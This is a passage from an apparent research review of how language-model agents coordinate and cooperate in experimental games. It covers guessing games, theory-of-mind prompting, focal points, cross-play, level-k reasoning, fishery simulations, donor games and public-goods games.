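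Riedl also tested the bias-corrected scores directly and found them above zero in all three conditions. But the evidence was strongest for the plain prompt (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02), so the practical criterion doesn't explain what the theory-of-mind prompt added. Emergence capacity provides better evidence of some synergy, because about a third of all groups passed that test individually, far more than expected by chance.

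### Other models and human groups

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| Groups that found the target | Plain | Personas | Personas and theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate of all four models, by an average of 11 points, which would be hard to explain by chance. Adding the theory-of-mind prompt lowered the rate for three of them. The average drop of six points could be chance, but there is no sign that also asking the models to think about other agents improved on personas alone.

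Most Llama 8B groups swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Riedl attributes this to the model's weaker theory of mind, but a small model might also fail because it can't keep track of the range or follow the instructions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Llama 8B passed the pooled test for *I*₃, the measure behind Riedl's claim about stability. Qwen3 did not pass, though its groups succeeded several times as often, so a high *I*₃ evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a group will succeed.

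Qwen3 had a different problem, which Riedl calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Once the feedback seemed to conflict with binary search, agents kept repeating their reasoning without settling on a guess. Some noted that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then went back to the instructions to look for a number in between, overlooking that the total also depends on guesses they couldn't see. Others alternated between taking the midpoint and adjusting to the group.

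Many Qwen3 agents did consider the other agents. Some recognised that the others' guesses might have changed but could not find out how, while some tried to assign the others specific numbers and then doubted them. One assumed that no other agent would change its guess. This assumption was false but useful because it let the agent choose a number, whereas reasoning about others can go on indefinitely if every agent tries to predict agents that are trying to predict it.

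To keep Qwen3 playing, Riedl added a line to the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. This makes Qwen3's results harder to compare with the other models' results, because repeating a guess is also a good way to end the deadlock.

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared groups of agents with the human groups from 2011. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In groups of 10 to 17 that were told how far their total was from the target, 19% of people and no agents kept the same number for a whole game. People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target, while agents kept changing theirs and tended to overcorrect.

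Maini and colleagues also tried a prompt that told each agent to develop a consistent role, different from the others', and to react less if the group seemed to be overreacting. With this prompt, the agents needed more rounds in five of six comparisons, even though they could now see the group's total. This casts some doubt on the value of asking for complementary roles, but the test covered only groups of two or three, where varied reactions didn't help people either. Mixing models in a group made its members' behaviour more varied but didn't improve the results.

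Training changed behaviour more reliably than prompting did. Maini and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for repeating its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. The untrained model almost never did this, and the fully trained model almost always did. Groups often did best at intermediate stages of training, when agents sometimes repeated their previous guess and sometimes changed it.

A developer can also change what agents see instead of what the prompt tells them to do. Ten copies of a small model tended to do better in a similar game when they could see each other's past guesses (Ilami and Heydari, 2026, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*).

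### Predicting a partner before choosing

The evidence for a theory-of-mind prompt is stronger in a game where an agent can see what its partner does. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. In each of ten rounds, two players choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither scores.

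GPT-4, the first player, played against a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose football every time, so it matched its partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It could have earned 85 by alternating too.

Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it was only observing the game. So it understood the pattern well before the end of the game but didn't act on it. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, GPT-4 showed literal but not functional theory of mind.

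To help GPT-4 coordinate, Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move before each choice and reason about the prediction, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then alternated from the fifth round on and matched its partner 80% of the time.

The method also worked with people. Among 195 participants, those who played against GPT-4 with the added prediction step coordinated more often than those who played against ordinary GPT-4, and they earned about 0.7 points more per round. They were also more likely to believe they had played against a person.

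Part of the benefit may come from reasoning before choosing, even when the reasoning isn't about the partner. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlaps with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They tested it only on GPT-4, and the other models in the study, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, are even less like current models. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so some may predict their partner without a special prompt.

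The difference between the two games may explain why the prompt worked better here. In the Battle of the Sexes, the partner follows a visible pattern, and GPT-4 can work out its best choice from a correct prediction. Riedl's agents can't see one another's guesses, so they have little basis for a prediction. Even with a good one, they wouldn't know which agents should move and which should stay.

### Whether claims of emergence need these measures

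*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) turned the approach into a general argument. Emergence here means a property that a group has but no single member does. Researchers speak of emergence or synergy when a team of agents outperforms its members, or when a person and an AI system succeed together after failing separately. But they rarely define these terms formally, so others can't compare or properly dispute their claims. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

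This criterion is useful because it can show that a claim of synergy is false. However well a group performs, it has no synergy if each agent's behaviour alone gives the same information about the outcome.

A positive result is harder to interpret. Riedl and Rosas give the example of two independent coin tosses where the outcome is "yes" only if both are heads, and they calculate that this has 0.31 bits of synergy. The same description fits two agents that do separate halves of a job without any contact, if each has a 50% chance of success and the job succeeds only when both halves do. Synergy may therefore be necessary for emergence, but it can't be sufficient if emergence means that the agents coordinated. Riedl and Rosas do tell researchers to rule out explanations other than interaction, such as cues that all the agents share. Yet in their own analysis of people working with AI systems,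 they treat any positive synergy as enough to meet the criterion.

The amount of synergy in this example also depends on how redundancy is defined. Setting redundancy to the smaller of the two individual contributions gives 0.5 bits of synergy for the same coin tosses. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and that theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. They recommend justifying these choices in advance and checking whether the result holds under different ones.

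Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge practical limits. A full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more variables, so researchers have to study a group of ten through pairs, triples or summary scores. The estimates need a lot of data and tend to be too high. Observing synergy in behaviour also doesn't reveal its cause, and finding the cause requires an experiment that changes something, such as the prompt. Riedl and Rosas present the decomposition partly as a way to clarify what simpler measures capture, not as a replacement for them.

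They write that theory-of-mind prompting shifts groups in the guessing game "toward synergy dominance", which goes beyond the original experiment's results. Fewer groups had significant synergy with that prompt than without it, and Riedl described the stable state it produced as "informationally redundant".

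## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

The agents in the guessing game were all copies of one model, following prompts from one researcher. Outside an experiment, an agent may have to work with another company's agent, built on a different model. If the two can't talk first, they need some other way to make compatible choices.

People often rely on conventions. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) traces the standard philosophical account to David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems in a group. In Britain, for example, people drive on the left. The right would work equally well if everybody used it, but a driver has to know which side the others use.

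Strangers who share no convention can look for a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. They measured coordination as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If six of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 47%.

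When told to coordinate, seven open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the middle option. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

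### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs it with an independently produced partner. A high score in self-play may depend on habits that no other partner shares. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that agents that learned the cooking game Overcooked V2 by self-play averaged 171 points across six kitchens in self-play, but −17 when paired with agents from another run of the same training program.

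If the game has two roles, the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* averages over both ways of assigning them:

cross-play score = ½ × [score(*i* first, *j* second) + score(*j* first, *i* second)].

Researchers call the problem of scoring well in cross-play, without practice or prior communication, zero-shot coordination.

### A cat, a dog and a light

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with very simple games. In Cat and Dog, Alice and Bob share a score. Alice sees a randomly chosen cat or dog on her side of a wall. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop, which earns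 half a point.

If they had agreed on a code, the light would earn them 10 points every time. Without one, "on" could mean either animal. Let *q* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, the expected score is

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, *q* is 0.5 and the expected score is 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her code. If Bob sees only the light and has no idea what it means, he should stop and take the half point.

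The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score in it. Gemini 3 Pro still used the light, with "on" always meaning the cat, a code that worked when both players were Gemini. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini, as Alice, wrote in its reasoning, "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but chose its usual code. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog, reasoning that turning on a light is an active warning.

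Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same position 100 times to find its usual choice. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. Two small models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B (about 1/70 the size of Qwen3-Max-Thinking), found the safe policy. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob, they stopped when the light was their only information.

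GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy. Using the light with a copy is reasonable, since a copy might well choose the same code, but GPT-5.2 had no code to share because it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. The two small models also became less cautious, removing the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%.

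Renaming the signals changed the models' choices too. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small models less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it when playing Alice. Focal points depend on labels, so Hayler and colleagues are too strict in arguing that the wording shouldn't matter because the payoffs are the same. "On" and "off" differ in a way that red and blue don't, so the GPT models had some reason to be more careful with the colours, but the small models' opposite reaction is harder to justify.

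Labels are also an unreliable basis for a code. Some agents that wrote their whole strategy as a program put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. In German, alphabetical order puts dog (*Hund*) before cat (*Katze*).

### Newer models and more reasoning

The results for three newer models were mixed.

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
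|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made a large difference to Claude Opus 5 but very little to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, the average score fell from 3.2 points at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

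They caution that Cat and Dog doesn't separate weak theory of mind from a failure to see that no convention exists. Alice may misjudge how Bob will read the light, or she may never consider that he could read it differently. The models were also very reluctant to give up the 5 points, which is a third possible cause. Asking Alice before she moves how likely Bob is to understand the light would help. A model that answers "50%" and uses the light anyway has literal but not functional theory of mind.

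### Agreeing on principles in advance

Developers might agree on general advice to put in their agents' prompts even if they can't agree on a code for every game. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text that tells agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could be swapped. They tried it in Cat and Dog with all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, counting each order of roles separately. Every pairing scored 5 points in each of its five games. Giving agents examples of good coordination in other games did not achieve this.

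The text nearly states the right answer to Cat and Dog, so this result mainly shows that the models can follow a rule. The rule also lowered scores in games where a convention would have helped. In a ten-round game with the same structure, partners can establish a code in the early rounds and use it afterward. Without the principles, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points in self-play and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With the principles, both gave up points for certainty in every round and scored 50.

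In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge without both being on it for long. The principles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to go first. The principles still reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

An automatic search produced a version about a third as long as the handwritten one, with instructions to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations the partner might make. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the shorter version, and the improvement carried over to some other models.

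### When both agents think ahead

More reasoning about a partner can also hurt when the reasoning is sound but the partner reasons in the same way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cars meeting on a narrow road. Each driver swerves to avoid the other, but both move to the same side and crash.

In this March 2026 study, depth means the number of steps an agent looks ahead in its partner's reasoning. A depth-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's choice. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner has depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner has depth 1.

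In the simplest test, two players each choose A or B. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose they have just made the same choice.

| Depth | Expects its partner to | So it will |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (makes no prediction) | Switch |
| 1 | Switch | Stay |
| 2 | Stay | Switch |

Two agents of depth 1 both stay and keep failing. Two agents of depth 0 also fail because they switch together, and an agent of depth 0 fails with one of depth 2. A pair succeeds if one agent looks exactly one step further than the other. An extra step by one agent can therefore turn a successful pair into a failing one, although depth isn't harmful in itself.

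Mu and colleagues built agents of each depth with Llama-3.3-70B (2024). Over 15 rounds in which agents remembered only the previous choice, pairs whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0. In a version of Overcooked, pairs whose depths differed by one averaged 44 to 51 steps to deliver a soup, while other pairs averaged between 84 steps and the limit of 100.

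Their adaptive agent estimates its partner's depth during play. Each turn, it works out what a partner of depth 0, 1 or 2 would do, acts on one of these predictions and then checks all three against the partner's actual move. One version, called Follow-the-Leader, uses whichever depth has made the fewest wrong predictions. The other, called Hedge, gives each depth *k* a weight *w*ₖ, which starts at 1, and reduces it after every wrong prediction:

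*w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ × *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 *w*ₖ.

The agent then picks a depth at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If depth 1 has been right twice and the other two depths have each been wrong twice, the agent acts on depth 1 about 79% of the time.

Both versions, Follow-the-Leader and Hedge, earned 70 to 75 points with partners of fixed depth. Follow-the-Leader earned 0 when paired with a copy of itself, because both copies revised their estimates in the same way at the same time. Hedge earned 64 to 68 with its copy, since random choices let the two copies act differently.

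The A-or-B game is weak evidence that estimating depth is useful, because a simple rule does almost as well. A player that repeated its choice after every success and tossed a coin after every failure would average about 70 points with any of the fixed-depth partners that remember one round. Overcooked is a better test. The adaptive agents took 44 to 58 steps with fixed-depth partners there, but those partners had the same three depths that the agents could consider. In a comparison that also included two agents not based on language models, the adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, and a conventionally trained agent averaged 49.

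Depth mattered less in a game with three options, where two choices are compatible with whatever the partner does. Most of the mismatched pairs earned 50 points or more in this game. Mu and colleagues also made the agents' choices more random in this test, so it's unclear how much the extra option contributed.

### Three tests with copies

Three other studies from 2026 pair each model with copies of itself. The studies differ in whether the copies receive the same information and whether they must make the same choice.

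In Rocca and colleagues' word game (July 2026), the copies have different professions. A tailor and a surgeon might choose between "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, the natural focal point is "stitches". If only the tailor knows, it's "scalpel". If neither knows, it's "bicycle", the only word with no link to a player's private information. They call these epistemic Schelling points, because the focal point depends on who knows what.

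Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well when only one player knew the other's profession, and about as well when both did. It struggled when neither knew, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded in 10 to 30% of these games with that prompt and almost always failed without it. Usually at least one copy of the model chose the word that suited its own profession. Each of these rates comes from only ten games per model.

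In August 2026, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues gave copies of a language model the same payoff table and told them that they were playing copies (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*). Each player chose once, without communicating. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the players get 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they average 1.2 points each, or 2.4 in total, compared with a total of 5 if both choose A.

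The researchers converted totals to a scale on which −1 is the worst outcome, 0 is the benchmark and 1 is the best outcome. Of 13 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in almost every type of two-player game. Smaller open models often beat the benchmark when the copies had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose differently.

Copies of a model can match without reasoning about each other, because the same model tends to give the same answer to the same question. That tendency makes it harder for them to differ when they have to, as it did in the guessing game. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored at least 0.86 in games where the copies had to differ. Two identical agents with identical prompts couldn't differ reliably, so it probably used some difference between the prompts, such as which copy was Player 1.

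Larger groups did worse. In team games with four to six agents and three options each, the 11 open models mostly scored below the benchmark. The researchers left out the two strongest models because of the cost.

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* by Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), the agents control two to six robots on a grid. Each robot must reach a different goal, and the aim is for the last one to arrive as early as possible. The robots rank the goals and exchange their rankings once. If several choose the same goal, each uses its own copy of the model to decide which robot should get it.

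Suppose Robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while Robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. If Robot 1 takes G, Robot 2 needs eight steps to reach H. If Robot 2 takes G and Robot 1 takes H, both finish within five steps. Both copies can see all these distances, so each can work out that Robot 2 should take G.

For comparison, the researchers replayed each run with the same initial rankings and a fixed rule that gave any disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot.

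| Model | Conflicts agreed in the first round | Average steps with the models' choices | Average steps with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 17.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 17.4 | 18.3 |

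With five of the seven models, the robots agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time by chance, so Llama 3.1 8B's 60.6% is poor. Robots that disagreed waited a step and tried once more. If they still disagreed, a random draw settled the conflict. This happened in 16.3% of conflicts with Llama 3.1 8B and almost never with Gemma 4 12B.

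The fixed rule is itself a convention, and it always produces agreement. The models' choices led to faster finishes because they took distance into account. A short program that compared the possible finishing times and broke ties by number could do the same without any disagreements.

The high agreement rates are also partly due to the design. The copies ran with randomness set to zero, and their prompts about a conflict differed only in which robot was asking. Rocca's copies had different professions and knowledge, so the same habit of choosing one's own word led them to different words. None of the three studies paired different models, so they did not test how well these agents would coordinate with an unfamiliar one.

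### Cross-play with stronger models

The best recent cross-play results come from a study that Chirra and colleagues released on 30 November 2026. Each agent had up to two hours to write a program for playing the game, test it in self-play and revise it. The researchers then paired programs from separate sessions, which had used differently worded prompts.

In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 179 points in self-play and 170 when paired with programs it wrote in other sessions. They also worked well with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1. Some programs modelled how a partner would respond, or detected when it departed from a convention and formed a new one. Weaker models' programs scored lower.

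This result is far better than those in Cat and Dog, but the tasks differ as well as the models' strength. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of cases in Cat and Dog, yet its cooking programs averaged 181 points in self-play and 159 in cross-play. Partners in Overcooked have time to adapt to each other, and the agents could revise their programs after testing them. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision seemed essential for consistently good cross-play. Their study didn't include Cat and Dog, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would remove the wall.

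GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and programs also coordinated well in two newly designed kitchens. This suggests that the coordination didn't depend on the models knowing the kitchens from their training data. Similar training could still give different models similar habits, which would help them coordinate with each other but not necessarily with people.

Conventions matter more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Regular human players do better by agreeing on what each hint implies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that teams combining Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini score between the two models' self-play results. Chirra and colleagues paired programs with a bot that follows one set of hint conventions and averages 21.1 out of 25 in self-play. A specialised learning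 method that averages about 24 in self-play scored only 5.2 with this bot. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the bot, and 20.3 when Fable had a written description of the conventions.

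## Cooperation when interests conflict

In the guessing and coordination games of the last two sections, the agents wanted the same outcome and only had to work out how to reach it. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, Red and Blue, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Red's points first.

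| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Red defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Blue does, Red gets one more point by defecting. The same is true for Blue, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

If Red and Blue play only once, predicting Blue's move doesn't help Red, because defecting earns Red more whatever Blue does. Prediction matters when the game repeats and Blue can react. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts five rounds on average. If Blue cooperates until Red defects and then defects for good, always cooperating earns Red 10 points on average, and always defecting earns 7. If Blue cooperates no matter what, cooperating still earns Red 10 points on average, but defecting earns 15. A Red that predicts Blue accurately and maximizes only its own points will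 therefore cooperate with a Blue that retaliates and exploit one that doesn't. Better theory of mind can lead to more cooperation or less, depending on the partner and the agent's goal.

### Sharing a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month (10 tons per agent) indefinitely, but the fish die out if less than 5 tons remain. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

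The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others never succeeded and typically used up the resource in the first month. Conversation helped the better models, whose overuse rose by 22% when they couldn't talk.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory that said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based it on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and it lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence also contains the sustainable amount, which the agents would otherwise have to work out. When models had to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. The sentence may therefore have helped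 by giving agents that amount, and a prompt with only the moral question would test the moral idea better.

The replication supports this explanation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model, and the models it retested succeeded or failed as before. It also tested GPT-4o-mini, whose five agents each caught 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake when they ran without the added sentence. With the sentence, each caught exactly 10 tons every month for a year. GPT-3.5 also survived all 12 months with the sentence, up from one without it. These models could keep to a limit once they had one, so greed was probably not the main reason they overfished.

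In groups that mixed models, GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk, and cut its catch after other agents proposed a limit. One GPT-4o-mini agent alongside four DeepSeek-V3 agents did no lasting harm. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish survived the year in one of three runs, and with three such agents, the fish were gone after the first month.

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house in which agents had to clear away rubbish. Nearly all the models succeeded, including several that had emptied the lake. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that an agent that tends to choose large amounts will empty a lake but clean a house. Either way, a model's result in one version is weak evidence of how cooperative it is in general.

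In GovSim, cooperation also correlated with theory of mind, but this doesn't show that reasoning about others made the fish stock last longer. Piatti and colleagues separately tested each model on questions where finding the sustainable limit required a belief about what the others would catch. Accuracy on these questions explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models, but accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch with no other agents involved explained 92%. Stronger models did better at all of these tasks, which could explain both correlations.

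### Handing down strategies

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether cooperation can develop over generations. In their donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up, and one member of each pair chooses how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor, and an agent gains from giving only if later donors reward it. To make that possible, donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, and what the agent that received that gift had given before, up to three steps back.

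After each game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and write their own. The researchers tested three models, running ten generations five times with each. Every agent in a run used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became much more generous in three of the five runs. GPT-4o's became slightly poorer in all five. Some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's societies improved for a while and then collapsed.

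The three successful Claude societies started with average donations of 50 to 54%, and the two that failed started with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

In a second version, a donor could pay to punish the recipient, who lost twice what the donor paid. Gemini's agents did this in 14% of encounters, which made their societies much poorer. Claude's societies did better than in the first version, but their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so if the option helped them at all, it must have worked mainly as a threat.

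Vallinder and Hughes attribute Claude's success largely to strategy. Generous agents prosper because others reward them, so their strategies survive and spread. But new agents also rewrite the strategies they read. If Claude tends to make each one slightly more generous, donations would rise even if the survivors were picked at random. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this bias.

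Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, raised the same objection in October and ran an experiment with the missing control. Their agents answered arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The second rise was about half as large as the first, though it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A similar bias could account for much of what happened in the donor game. The three models would still differ, but perhaps in how they rewrite advice rather than in how well they reward generosity.

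### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A 2025 experiment suggested that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the *N* members of the group share it equally. An agent that contributes *c*ᵢ tokens therefore earns

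20 − *c*ᵢ + 1.6 × (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

When all seven agents were in one group, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor. Each round, agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. The prompt explained the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
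|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Four models that answer without extended reasoning contributed the most, ahead of the reasoning models, and Llama matched the 18.3 tokens that people had contributed in an earlier study. The four models sustained their contributions mostly by rewarding each other, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

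But only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode most of the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened. Its average contribution also rose with reasoning effort, though one would expect it to fall if reasoning undermined cooperation. The study has no pair of models that differ only in whether they reason, so other differences in training could explain the gap.

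Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also presented the game as a story to Llama and o1-mini, to check how much the wording mattered. Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini's behaviour changed only moderately, so the difference between them comes mainly from the models, not the wording. The prompt gave no goal, so each model had to assume one. Llama wrote about maximising the project's earnings, and o1-mini about maximising its own payoff.

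### Asking agents to predict an opponent

Akata and colleagues helped GPT-4 coordinate by having it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, tried a similar prompt in a game where the players' interests conflict. Six small models played ten-round games against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. The three smallest also played each other. The models were always told to maximise their own points, and in the theory-of-mind version they were also asked to predict the opponent's next move.

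| Share of moves that were cooperative | Ordinary prompt | Theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.2% | 48.5% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 90.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 51.4% | 57.4% |

Falcon 3 3B changed most with the theory-of-mind prompt. It predicted that its opponent would cooperate about a third of the time and defected anyway, which raised its score from 2,081 to 2,228 points. With the same prompt, Qwen2 7B cooperated 95% of the time after its opponent had just exploited it, up from 59%, and its score fell from 841 to 686.

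Qwen2.5 3B cooperated less overall with the theory-of-mind prompt, even though it cooperated at least as often as without the prompt after any given outcome in the previous round. The overall drop probably occurred because the other two small models, which had the same prompt, were now defecting against it.

Probably none of these changes came from predicting the opponent. The models had to write their own move before the prediction, with no reasoning in between, so the written prediction came too late to guide the move. The theory-of-mind prompt was also the only one to use the word "opponent", which could itself make a small model more competitive. Asking for the prediction first, and calling the other player a "partner" in half of the games, would help to separate these effects.

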